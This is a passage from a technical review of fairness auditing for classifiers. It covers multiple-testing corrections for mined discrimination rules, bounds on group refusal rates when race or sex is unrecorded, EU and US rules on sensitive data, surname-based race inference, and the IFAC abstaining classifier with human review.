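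A p-value threshold of 0.01 allows a false alarm in up to 1% of the tests where no real difference exists. If the underlying rates were equal for all 1.45 million German credit rules with a sensitive part, testing them all would yield up to 0.01 × 1,450,000 = 14,500 false alarms on average. An exact test usually yields fewer, because small groups allow only a few possible p-values and most of those are not close to 0.01. Overlap between rules doesn't change the average, but it makes false alarms cluster, since one coincidence can affect thousands of similar rules.

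A minimum confidence removes only some of these false alarms. Suppose a classifier predicts "low income" for 45% of the people in many large contexts, regardless of sex, and each context includes six women. The probability that all six get the prediction is 0.45^6 = 0.8%. When this happens, the rule about the women has a confidence of 100%, p2 is about 45% and z is about 2.7, so the rule passes every filter. Among 1,000 such contexts, the method would flag about eight as unfair to women. Lenders and colleagues do not describe any correction for the number of rules tested.

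The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.01 / 1,450,000, or about 7 in a billion. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 1%, but rules about small groups are less likely to pass. With rates of 90% and 40%, a rule needs about 13 people in each group to pass at 0.01, but just over 60 after the correction. The correction would exclude most of the groups that rule mining is meant to find.

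An auditor who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged rules. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no larger than k/m times the chosen rate. It flags that rule and all those before it. If the auditor chooses a rate of 10% and the procedure flags 200 rules, about 20 of them may be false alarms. The p-value threshold is then 0.1 × 200 / 1,450,000, or 0.000014, and about 35 people in each group are enough to flag a difference between group rates of 90% and 40%. The procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent and under some kinds of dependence. A version that allows for any dependence has a threshold about 15 times lower with this many rules.

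#### Significant pattern mining and fresh data

Significant pattern mining builds the correction for multiple tests into the search. One approach uses an observation that the statistician Robert Tarone published in 1990. If 2 of 18 people are older and 2 have bad credit, a rule linking the two traits can't have a p-value below 1/153. When the Bonferroni-corrected threshold is lower than that, the rule can't cause a false alarm, so the auditor need not count it as a test. Leaving out all such rules reduces the number by which the threshold is divided. This makes the remaining groups easier to detect, but it excludes the smallest groups from the start. The search has to find the threshold and the list of testable rules together, because each depends on the other.

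Another approach shuffles the sensitive attributes among the records, so that any remaining gap is due to chance. The program repeats the whole search on many shuffled copies of the data and records the smallest p-value from each. A rule found in the original data passes if its p-value is lower than the smallest one in 99% of the copies. Near-duplicate rules hardly affect this threshold, because their p-values rise and fall together. The repeated searches are slow. Ruggieri and colleagues needed 51.5 seconds to extract and check the rules at a minimum support of 1%, so 1,000 copies would have taken over 14 hours on their machine, plus the time to find the frequent itemsets.

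A simpler solution is to mine one set of records, choose the 50 most worrying rules, and test only those on another set. The corrected threshold is then 0.01/50 = 0.0002, and about 26 people in each group are enough to meet it when the rates are 90% and 40%. The second set also gives an unbiased estimate of the gap. For the eight groups of six women in the example above, the classifier would predict "low income" for about 45% of new women, instead of the 100% found in the search. But splitting a fixed dataset leaves fewer people for both the search and the test, and a rare group may hardly appear in the second set.

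Fresh data are often easier to get for a classifier than for human decisions, because the auditor only has to run the classifier on new people's records. Lenders and colleagues already apply the mined rules to a second validation set when tuning their abstaining classifier. They could retest the gaps on that set before relying on them.

### Rules that describe nearly the same people

Even a list without false alarms can be far too long. Suppose the two older bank customers share ten other characteristics, such as renting their homes and having a telephone. An auditor can add any selection of these to the rule, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 conditions. All of them match the same two people and have a confidence of 100%. Their lifts differ because each extra characteristic changes the context with which the two are compared. If the auditor ranks the rules by lift, the version that makes these two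 people look worst off will come first.

A program can remove exact duplicates by grouping rules that match the same people and have the same prediction. For near-duplicates, it can measure overlap by dividing the number of people who match both rules by the number who match either. Two groups of 50 and 48 people with 47 in common have an overlap of 47/51, or 92%. The auditor then needs another threshold for how much overlap makes two rules the same finding.

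The auditor's choice of which description to keep also matters. Genga and colleagues point out that when one rule adds conditions to another, an analyst may not know whether the problem concerns only the smaller group or everyone in the larger one. A report about women in sales aged 60 to 69 understates the problem if the classifier treats all women in sales badly, while a report about all women in sales wrongly includes the younger ones if only the older ones are treated badly.

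When a rule with a sensitive attribute and a rule without one match nearly the same people, an auditor cannot tell from the records which characteristic affected the decisions. According to Genga and colleagues, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed in 2009 to discard a sensitive rule if another rule has a similar confidence and uses a non-sensitive characteristic that strongly correlates with the sensitive one. For example, an auditor might discard a rule about women in favour of one about part-time workers. Unless someone first judges whether the non-sensitive characteristic justifies the prediction, the auditor may discard evidence of redlining.

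### Checking mined rules with regression

Genga and colleagues treat the mined rules as hypotheses and use regression to reduce their number. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Mine the rules.** The program keeps those that reach a minimum support and a minimum confidence.
2. **Turn rules into models.** For each set of attributes that appears in a rule, it fits a regression that predicts the outcome from those attributes and their combinations. A rule about unemployed women and one about employed men lead to the same model, since both use sex and employment.
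3. **Compare the models.** If one model contains all the attributes of another plus some more, an analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the extra attributes significantly improve the fit. If they do not, the program prefers the simpler model.
4. **Read off the groups.** In the remaining models, it reports each coefficient with a p-value of at most 0.05, together with the characteristics it belongs to.

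The coefficients are easy to misread. Genga and colleagues give a made-up example in which a bank labels people as high or low risk. The coefficient is 0.2 for being unemployed, −1.2 for being a woman, and 1.1 for the combination. Since e^1.1 is about 3, they conclude that being female and unemployed triples the baseline risk. But in this kind of regression, an unemployed woman's odds also depend on the coefficient for women. Her odds of being labelled high risk are therefore e^(−1.2 + 1.1) = 0.90 times those of an unemployed man. An auditor who flagged unemployed women because of the 1.1 coefficient would flag a group that the bank treats slightly better than unemployed men.

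Genga and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial datasets of 10,000 people, with built-in discrimination against one to three groups defined by age and other attributes. They tried various minimum supports and confidences. Rule mining alone produced an average of 25 rules per run and a maximum of 131. After they compared models, an average of 7.4 models remained, with an average of 3.6 significant coefficients each. Multiplying these averages gives about 27 coefficients, so an analyst may have as many items to read as before, although they are grouped into about seven models.

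Most of the results were only partly right. Models had 3.6 coefficients on average: 0.4 matched a disadvantaged group exactly, 2.6 matched part of a group's description, and 0.5 had nothing to do with any disadvantaged group. Every mined rule matched a disadvantaged group at least partly, so the regression step introduced some errors. Genga and colleagues also report that the combined method gives a much higher density of useful results than rule mining alone. This is hard to reconcile with their averages, because they count partial matches as acceptable, and every mined rule met that standard.

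The clearest benefit of the combined method is that its results depended less on the thresholds. Changing the minimum confidence made little difference to it, while the quality of the mined rules varied with both minimums. But each disadvantaged group made up a quarter of the data, or 2,500 people, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups of 20 or 50. The regression also uses the same records as the search, so its p-values do not account for the number of rules the program had already searched. For a small group in which everyone gets the same prediction, like the two older bank customers, an ordinary logistic regression that includes the combination has no finite estimate for the combination's coefficient.

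## When the data do not record the sensitive attribute

All the calculations so far require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data. Some institutions never collected it, some have inconsistent records, and some people decline to answer.

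A classifier that never receives race or sex can still treat groups differently, as in the working-hours example. If the auditor's records also omit sex, the gap between women and men remains, but the auditor cannot measure it directly. For the 200 older salespeople at the bank, the auditor would see only the totals, 105 refusals and 95 loans. Even an auditor who knew that 50 of the applicants were women could not tell how many of them the bank had refused, so selection lift could be anything from −0.70 (no women refused) to 0.63 (all women refused).

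To narrow that range, the auditor needs a link between the missing attribute and something the records do contain. Ruggieri and colleagues worked out two ways to use such a link.

### Inferring a group's rate from a neighbourhood

The main example is redlining. The lender described earlier gives a bad credit rating to 95% of the people in one New York neighbourhood. Its records do not include race, but according to the census, 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Suppose that the lender refuses everyone with a bad rating and that its refusal rate for the whole city is 25%.

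Of every 100 people in the neighbourhood, 80 are Black and the lender accepts five. Even if all five are Black, it refuses 75 of the 80 Black residents. Their refusal rate is therefore at least 75/80 = 93.75%, which is 3.75 times the city's rate.

The general version, Theorem 6.2 in the paper, uses four numbers. The first two come from the lender's records and the others from outside knowledge:

- γ is the refusal rate among people with some recorded characteristic, such as living in the neighbourhood.
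- δ is the refusal rate in the whole context, here the city.
- β1 is the share of the protected group that has the characteristic, or a figure known to be no higher than that share.
- β2 is the share of people with the characteristic who belong to the protected group, or again a figure known to be no higher.

The result is a lower bound:

protected group's refusal rate ≥ (β1/β2) × (β2 + γ − 1)

Dividing the bound by δ gives a lower bound on extended lift, which is the group's rate divided by the rate for the whole context. Ruggieri and colleagues prove the bound essentially by counting people.

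1. **Find the smallest overlap.** If 80% of the residents are Black and the lender refuses 95% of residents, at least 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 75% of residents are both.
2. **Convert it to a share of the group.** The people who are in the group and have the characteristic make up β2 of everyone with the characteristic and β1 of the group. Multiplying by β1/β2 therefore turns a share of the neighbourhood into a share of the group.
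3. **Assume the best about everyone else.** The records don't identify group members who lack the characteristic, so the bound counts none of them as refused.

In the redlining example, the protected group is Black residents of that neighbourhood, so β1 is 1 because all of them live there. A claim about all Black New Yorkers would need a different β1. If half of them lived in the neighbourhood, their refusal rate would be at least 46.9%, or 1.9 times the city's. If a tenth did, the lower bound would be 9.4%, which would not be evidence of a disadvantage because it is below the city's rate of 25%.

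The bound also does not show that the lender treats Black residents worse than their neighbours. The lender refuses between 15 and 20 of the other 20 residents, so their refusal rate is between 75% and 100% and could be higher than the Black residents' rate. The finding is that the lender refuses almost everyone in a mostly Black district.

### How quickly the bound weakens

The redlining bound is strong because the lender refuses nearly everyone in the neighbourhood. If 75% of the residents were Black instead of 80%, the bound would fall only from 3.75 to 3.73. This low sensitivity to the percentage is useful because the census describes residents, and the racial mix of the lender's applicants may be different.

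When the bad outcome is rare, the bound is much more fragile. Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate this with German bank customers who had a critical credit history, small savings and no checking account, and had lived in the same place for about three years or more. Only 2.7% of them had bad credit, compared with 16.7% of those aged 30 or under. Suppose an analyst knows that 95% of these young customers are non-single women and that 70% of the non-single women in this context are young. The women's rate of bad credit is then at least

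(0.70/0.95) × (0.95 + 0.167 − 1) = 8.6%

This is 3.19 times the rate in the context. The actual figure for people recorded in the data as non-single women was 3.37. The next table shows what happens if the analyst is less sure how many of the young customers are women.

| Known minimum share of women among the young customers | Lower bound on the women's rate | Lower bound on extended lift |
|---|---|---|
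| 95% | 8.6% | 3.19 |
| 90% | 5.2% | 1.93 |
| 85% | 1.4% | 0.52 |

Young customers who are not women might account for much of the bad credit. If they make up 5% of the young customers, at least 11.7 of the 16.7 percentage points must come from women, but if they make up 10%, the minimum falls to 6.7 points. If women make up less than about 83% of the young customers, the bound is zero. The other share has less effect, and reducing it from 70% to 66.5% lowers the bound only to 3.03.

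Ruggieri and colleagues also tested how many discriminatory rules an analyst could find in this way. They took the "outside" knowledge from the German data themselves, which gave them millions of exact facts. They expect a real analyst to have a few thousand at most. With a minimum support of 0.3%, they could infer 390 rules with a glift (the larger of the extended lifts for good and bad credit) of at least 4. When they limited the outside facts to those with at most three characteristics in the condition, the highest glift they could infer was 2.45, for two rules. Small, badly treated subgroups are therefore the hardest to find without the sensitive attribute, because outside statistics are rarely detailed enough.

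A bank can also use the method to check a rule it has not yet adopted. In the loan records of another bank, Ruggieri and colleagues looked at clients with loans of about three years in districts with high crime and unemployment. Repayment problems affected 6% of these clients, but 25% of those whose district had only one or two cities. All the clients in this second group were over 56, and they made up 80% of the clients over 56 in the first group. If the bank began refusing people from such districts, it would be refusing older people. Ruggieri and colleagues put the older clients' rate of problems at 4.2 times the average or more, but 4.2 is the ratio of the rate in those districts to the average (25% to 6%). Their formula gives a rate for older clients of at least 0.8 × 25% = 20%, or 3.3 times the average.

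### Inferring a group's rate from everyone else's

The neighbourhood method cannot infer women's refusal rate from men's, because no men are women and β2 would be zero. Theorem 7.2 covers this case with simple arithmetic. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group's rate and everyone else's, so anyone who knows the overall rate p, the others' rate p2 and the group's share w can solve for the group's rate:

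p1 = p2 + (p − p2)/w

Selection lift, expressed as a difference, is then (p − p2)/w. This formula helps someone who has only published rates. An auditor whose records identify every man could instead count the remaining people.

Ruggieri and colleagues apply the theorem to German customers recorded as single men who rented their homes, had been in their jobs for one to four years and wanted a new car. All the workers recorded as non-foreign had good credit, compared with 90% of the whole context. If exactly half the people were foreign workers, the foreign workers' rate of good credit was 1 + (0.9 − 1)/0.5 = 80%. Their rate of bad credit was 20%, twice the overall 10%, and this matches the true glift of 2.0. (Given the reversed code, these "foreign workers" were really the Germans.)

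If the analyst knows only that the share is between 49.5% and 50.5%, the theorem gives a weaker result. The highest possible rate of good credit is

0.9/0.495 + (1 − 1/0.505) × 1 = 83.8%

The rate of bad credit is then at least 16.2%, and the lower bound on glift is 1.62. Most of the drop from 2.0 comes from the formula, which uses 49.5% in one place and 50.5% in another, although the share can have only one value. If the formula used the same value in both places, the rate of bad credit would be 10% divided by the share, which is at least 19.8%, and the bound would be 1.98.

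Uncertainty affects the estimated rates of small groups more, because the formula divides by the group's share. If a group makes up 2% of a context, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the overall rate changes the group's estimated rate by 5 points.

### What the law allows an auditor to collect

An auditor who had the sensitive attribute would not need these bounds, but the law restricts who may collect it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that lenders in the United States must collect race and ethnicity from mortgage applicants but generally may not collect them from applicants for other loans. Regulators have therefore inferred race from other data, most prominently in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a New York insurance circular also contemplate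 the use of inferred race.

In 2026, the European Union relaxed its rules on using sensitive data to test AI systems for bias. Article 10 of the 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their datasets for bias, as van Bekkum (2024) describes in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Article 10(5) made an exception that let those providers process specially protected personal data for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both providers and users of other AI systems. The new article permits these additional organisations to test for bias but does not require them to.

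Processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
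- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

An organisation may have to explain why it could not rely on census figures. A good reason would be that they give only weak bounds for rare outcomes and small groups. The ban on access by other parties may make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor, who would then have to rely on the organisation's own calculations.

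The exception covers only the "special categories" of data protection law. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European bank could therefore rely on the ordinary data protection rules to look for unfair treatment of older saleswomen, but it would need the exception to add ethnicity to the search.

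### Guessing race from names and addresses

Auditors who lack the attribute often estimate it for each person. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a surname with a place of residence:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a district has 0.3% of all Black people and 0.1% of all white people. The probability that someone with that surname in that district is Black is 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 67%. The method requires surname and place to be independent among people of the same race, and they are not when relatives live near each other.

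Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. Their data covered 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. The method assigned each voter the most probable race. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black. But it labelled only 65% of all Black voters as Black, and nearly a third as white.

Such errors can hide a subgroup from rule mining. Suppose a classifier refuses 90% of Black applicants and 40% of the others. Suppose also that the labels are as accurate as in North Carolina, so that about 26% of the people labelled Black are not Black and about 10% of the people labelled not Black are Black. If these errors are unrelated to the refusals, the refusal rates for the two labelled groups would be 77% and 45%, and selection lift would fall from 0.50 to 0.32. An auditor using a minimum confidence of 85%, as in Lenders and colleagues'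 method, would miss the rule that Black applicants are refused, because its confidence would be only 77%.

In practice the labelling errors are often related to the outcome, and the measured gap can then grow. Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. By stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Random labelling errors would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42, because both the errors and the premiums varied with an area's racial make-up and income. After adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74). For Hispanic voters, the unadjusted gap was slightly smaller with inferred race. This is a hard test for the method because place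 affects both the label and the premium, and a classifier that uses ZIP codes would create the same difficulty.

Researchers can keep the probabilities instead of giving each person one label. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tries this on the Adult census data, treating race as unknown and then checking the estimates against the recorded race. With four racial categories there are three gaps to estimate, and the data were far more informative about some combinations of these gaps than others. For the best-measured combination, the estimate was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), close to the 0.028 calculated from recorded race. That estimate is only two standard errors from zero even though it compares whole racial groups, so an estimate for a subgroup of 50 people would be much less certain.

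Missing labels may matter less for choosing how to repair a classifier. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from several repair methods in four prediction tasks built from American census data. The recommended method changed in 37% of comparisons, but it changed in 54% when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a different random seed. But Tomar used the complete labels to measure the results and counted only groups with at least 25 people in the test data, so the experiment does not show that an auditor without labels could find a small, badly treated subgroup.

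## From a flagged subgroup to a decision about one person

An auditor who knows each person's sex and race can list the at-risk subgroups, but the classifier still has to handle the next applicant who belongs to one. Lenders and colleagues designed IFAC (Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier) for this situation. Most abstaining classifiers pass a case to a person only when the prediction is uncertain, but IFAC also does so when the prediction looks unfair. It adds three checks to an ordinary classifier.

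1. **Subgroup.** IFAC looks for a mined rule that matches the person and the prediction. If there is none, the prediction counts as fair.
2. **Similar people.** If a rule matches, IFAC applies situation testing, which compares the outcomes of the most similar people inside and outside the reference group. The prediction counts as unfair only if it fails this check too.
3. **Certainty.** IFAC compares the classifier's estimated probability for its prediction with a threshold. There is one threshold for fair predictions and another for unfair ones.

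| | Probability above the threshold | Probability below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Keep the prediction | Withhold it and ask a person |
| Unfair | Withhold it and ask a person | Flip it to the opposite prediction |

Lenders and colleagues use "reject" to mean that IFAC withholds a prediction, not that the bank refuses the applicant. The rules also cover white men whom the classifier favours, so IFAC can withhold or flip a high-income prediction as well.

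### The woman in sales, step by step

The woman in the opening example is white and married, has a high school diploma and works 40 to 49 hours a week in the private sector. The classifier predicts that she has a low income, with a probability of 74.17%.

She matches the rule about older saleswomen (90% against 40%), so IFAC runs the second check. Lenders and colleagues find the three white men most similar to her and the three most similar people who are not white men. All six have a high school diploma and a private-sector job.

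| Group | Marital status | Weekly hours | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Married | 40–49 | High income |
| White men | Married | 40–49 | High income |
| White men | Divorced | 40–49 | Low income |
| Everyone else | Married | 40–49 | Low income |
| Everyone else | Widowed | 40–49 | Low income |
| Everyone else | Married | 30–39 | Low income |

Her discrimination score is the difference between the two shares with a high income, 2/3 − 0/3 = 0.67. This is above the cut-off, so the prediction counts as unfair. Its probability of 74.17% is also above the certainty threshold for unfair predictions, so IFAC withholds the prediction and a person decides. If the probability had been below that threshold, IFAC would have predicted a high income without human review.

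Six neighbours are too few to establish much about her case, though they illustrate the method. If the two high incomes had been assigned at random among the six people, both would have gone to white men one time in five.

### Why a rule cannot settle one person's case

The classifier predicts a low income for 90 of every 100 older saleswomen. It would predict a low income for only 40 of them if it did so at the same rate as for other older salespeople. Even if the two groups were alike in every other respect, we could not tell from the rule which of the 90 women would have received the same prediction anyway.

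One rule can also flag people whose situations differ. Lenders and colleagues describe two Black women flagged by the same rule, one of whom is the manager in the earlier example. Most of the ten white men most similar to each woman have high incomes. A reviewer could reasonably let the manager's low-income prediction stand. But the second woman's neighbours match her in working hours and education, so a reviewer could reasonably overturn her prediction.

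Situation testing takes its name from a legal method in which testers who differ only in a protected characteristic apply for the same job or flat. In 2011, Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini adapted the idea to existing records. Their program searches the data for people who resemble the person in question. The analyst has to choose how to measure similarity, how many neighbours to use, and how large a difference counts as discrimination.

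#### Measuring similarity

Alvarez and Ruggieri use the same distance function as Luong and colleagues. It compares two people attribute by attribute and takes the average:

distance = sum of the differences on each attribute / number of attributes

For a category such as marital status, the difference is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they do not. For a number, it is the gap between their values divided by the largest gap in the data. The distance excludes the sensitive attributes. The divorced man differs from the saleswoman in one of the four attributes that Lenders and colleagues list for the neighbours (marital status, education, hours and type of employer), so his distance from her is 1/4 = 0.25.

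How numbers are treated affects who counts as a neighbour. If hours are grouped into bands and treated as categories, the woman working 30 to 39 hours is also at a distance of 0.25, and so is someone working under ten hours. If hours are treated as a number from 0 to 80, a difference of ten hours adds only (10/80)/4 ≈ 0.03 to the distance.

The function also gives every attribute the same weight. If education is treated as a category, a man who differs from the saleswoman only in being divorced is as far from her as one who differs only in having a doctorate, although education probably affects income more than marital status does. In *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) develops an alternative distance function that is learned from the data. IFAC can use either kind.

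#### The number of neighbours and the cut-off

Chance has a large effect on the score when the search uses few neighbours, but a search for many has to include people who are less similar. Lenders and colleagues used ten neighbours from each group and a cut-off of 0.3 in their main experiments, and five neighbours and a cut-off of 0.2 in their interface. They leave both settings to an expert who knows the task.

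The interface's settings make false alarms much more likely. Suppose half of the comparable white men and half of the other comparable people have high incomes, so there is no real difference. With ten neighbours and a cut-off of 0.3, the score exceeds the cut-off only if at least four more white men than others have high incomes, which happens by chance about 6% of the time. With five neighbours and a cut-off of 0.2, a difference of two people is enough, which happens about 17% of the time. Alvarez and Ruggieri guard against false alarms by requiring a confidence interval that excludes the cut-off, but IFAC uses the score alone.

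#### Who the neighbours are, and which outcomes count

The rule about older saleswomen compares women with men, but the situation test compares white men with everyone else. For a Black woman, "everyone else" may be mostly white women, because there are more of them in the data. In that case, her score shows little about how the classifier treats Black women in particular.

It also matters whether the neighbours' outcomes are predicted or recorded. The tables for the saleswoman show predictions, but the later description of IFAC uses the labels in the training data, which in the income task are people's recorded incomes. With recorded incomes, a score of 0.67 means that white men similar to her actually earned more than other people similar to her, so it describes pay rather than the classifier's predictions. She would still fail the check even if the classifier had correctly predicted her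 income and those of all six neighbours.

### How many predictions IFAC may withhold

The user sets the coverage, which is the share of cases that IFAC must decide without human help, and a weight that determines what share of withheld predictions IFAC may use for unfair cases. IFAC then calculates its certainty thresholds on a second validation set.

Suppose this set has 3,600 people and the coverage is 80%, so IFAC may withhold 720 predictions. Suppose also that 500 predictions fail both fairness checks.

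| Weight | Unfair, withheld | Unfair, flipped | Fair but uncertain, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 180 | 320 | 540 |

With a weight of 0.25, IFAC can withhold at most 180 unfair predictions. It picks the 180 with the highest probabilities and flips the rest. If 900 predictions failed the checks and the weight was 1, IFAC would withhold 720, flip the other 180 and have no capacity left for fair but uncertain cases. Because "certain" has no fixed cutoff, whether the saleswoman's 74.17% leads to a human review or an automatic flip depends on how many other people IFAC flags and how many cases the bank is willing to review.

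When there are only two possible predictions, a classifier chooses the one it considers more likely. If its probabilities are accurate, even a prediction with a probability of 52% is right more often than its opposite. This conflicts with the reason Lenders and colleagues give for the flips, which is that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. Their results fit this objection, since lower weights, and therefore more flips, reduced accuracy, especially at high coverage. Lower weights also narrowed the differences between groups in how often the classifier predicted the good outcome.

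### Results on income and court data

Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on the American income data and on the Wisconsin court records, where the classifier predicts whether a defendant will not reoffend. In the court data, race was the only sensitive attribute and white defendants were the reference group. They used 40% of the records for training, 15% for mining rules, 15% for setting the certainty thresholds and 30% for testing. They divided the test records at random into ten parts and averaged the results.

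They built IFAC on three types of classifier with default settings: a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. They compared it with the same classifiers without abstention and with versions that withheld only the least certain predictions. Both abstaining methods had 80% coverage, and IFAC's weight was 1.

The table gives the results for income. A false negative here is a person with a high income for whom the classifier predicts a low one. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest false negative rates among six groups defined by race and sex.

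| Classifier and method | Accuracy | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no abstention | 78% | 27 points |
| Random forest, uncertainty only | 83% | 40 points |
| Random forest, IFAC | 80% | 20 points |
| Neural network, no abstention | 80% | 35 points |
| Neural network, uncertainty only | 86% | 50 points |
| Neural network, IFAC | 83% | 25 points |
| XGBoost, no abstention | 81% | 33 points |
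| XGBoost, uncertainty only | 87% | 65 points |
| XGBoost, IFAC | 84% | 29 points |

Abstaining only when uncertain gave the highest accuracy but widened the gap for every classifier. IFAC had the smallest gap each time, with accuracy about three points lower. The rates for each group show where the random forest's improvement came from.

| Group | No abstention | Uncertainty only | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
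| White men | 33% | 26% | 37% |
| White women | 57% | 54% | 44% |
| Black men | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Black women | 60% | 67% | 49% |
| Other men | 44% | 30% | 41% |
| Other women | 59% | 54% | 52% |

Compared with no abstention, IFAC narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest error rates by seven points. Four of those points came from a rise in the lowest rate, which was for white men. The highest rate fell by only three points, from 60% for Black women to 57% for Black men, whose own rate did not improve. The rate for white women fell most. The rate for Black women fell by 11 points, but its standard error was also about 11 points, so some of that drop may be chance.

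These figures cover only the predictions that IFAC did not withhold, so a group's error rate can fall without anyone being better off. Suppose 100 women have high incomes and the classifier wrongly predicts low incomes for 57 of them. If IFAC withholds 20 of the wrong predictions, 37 of the remaining 80 are wrong, and the error rate falls from 57% to 46%. If the reviewer then decides that all 20 women have low incomes, 57 women are still misjudged.

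On the court records the benefits were small. A false negative there is someone the classifier expected to reoffend but who did not. With the random forest, the gap in false negative rates between racial groups was 14 points without abstention, 13 with uncertainty-based abstention and 10 with IFAC, and both abstaining methods had 65% accuracy. With the neural network, the gaps were 17, 14 and 13 points. With XGBoost, the gap was 14 points for all three methods. Both abstaining methods also widened the gap in how often XGBoost predicted the good outcome, from 16 points to 18, so IFAC did not protect against this side effect of abstaining.

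### When the rules alone decide

Lenders and colleagues suspected that IFAC flagged too few predictions in the court data because its second check, situation testing, was too strict. They lowered the cut-off for this check from 0.3 to 0 and repeated the experiment with the random forest. The differences between racial groups in error rates and in rates of good predictions shrank further, almost to zero.

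They describe this as a test in which every prediction that matches a rule counts as unfair, whatever the neighbours' outcomes. But by their formula, the score must still exceed the cut-off. A defendant whose white neighbours fare no better than the others has a score of 0 or less, so the prediction would not count as unfair. Switching the check off completely would require a cut-off below −1, the lowest possible score.

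The test suggests that situation testing was limiting IFAC's effect on the group averages, but it does not show that the extra flagged predictions were unfair. If IFAC withholds or flips more unfavorable predictions about Black defendants, their rate of favorable predictions rises among the remaining cases, whether or not the unfavorable predictions were justified.

A much simpler method might do the same, such as withholding a fixed share of the bad predictions for each disadvantaged group, starting with the least certain, without mining any rules. Lenders and colleagues did not try such a method, or situation testing without the rules. They left out an existing method for fair abstention because it handles only one sensitive attribute with two values, but they could have tested it on the court data by comparing white defendants with all others. The experiments therefore show that IFAC can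 narrow gaps between groups, but not how much of this is due to finding small subgroups such as older saleswomen.

Rules also give a reviewer a reason for the flag. For example, a loan officer can investigate the claim that women in their sixties who work in sales get this prediction far more often than similar men. Lenders et al. consider these explanations their most important contribution, so the value of their work depends largely on how reviewers use them.

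### What the reviewer sees

In July 2025, Lenders and colleagues presented an interface for people who review IFAC's decisions. The first page shows each group's size, its rate of high-income predictions (44% for white men, for example) and its at-risk subgroups. A user who clicks on a subgroup sees its members and what IFAC did with each prediction.

The example is again white women with an associate degree who work more than 50 hours a week (confidence 100%, selection lift 0.68). All four of these women in the test set also fail the situation test. The classifier gave one of them only a 52% probability of "low income", so IFAC suggests flipping that prediction. It withholds the predictions for the other three.

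One of the three is a married woman in her fifties who works in medical services. Her discrimination score of 0.8 means that four more of her five white male neighbours have high incomes than of her five other neighbours. The interface lists all ten neighbours and marks in orange every value that differs from hers. Most of the neighbours who are not white men differ from her in age, and some of the white men differ in age, type of employer or occupation. Part of the score could therefore reflect differences between jobs, and the reviewer has to judge whether those differences justify the prediction. Lenders and colleagues suggest finding out more about her, such as her exact job in health care.

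The interface is a prototype for the income data. Users can't yet change a decision or see how a change would affect the gaps between groups. Lenders and colleagues walk through the example themselves and call for user studies, so it is unknown whether IFAC's explanations help people make better decisions.

### Whether human reviewers reduce discrimination

Experiments with other systems give some reason for doubt. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a European Commission study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more for choosing people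 who had performed well.

Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Users of the generic system followed its advice as often as users of the fair system followed theirs, even though Gaudeul and colleagues had told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

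The advice changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided without advice favoured women over comparable men. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair system did not remove the bias in favour of Germans. People's own preferences influenced their choices equally strongly with either system or without one. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

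The professionals with AI advice also saw how the system graded each applicant's characteristics, including gender and nationality. IFAC's reviewers would instead see which predictions may be unfair and why, and IFAC withholds those predictions rather than recommending them. But it doesn't tell reviewers when a difference in hours or occupation justifies a low-income prediction, so they could decide by their own preferences.

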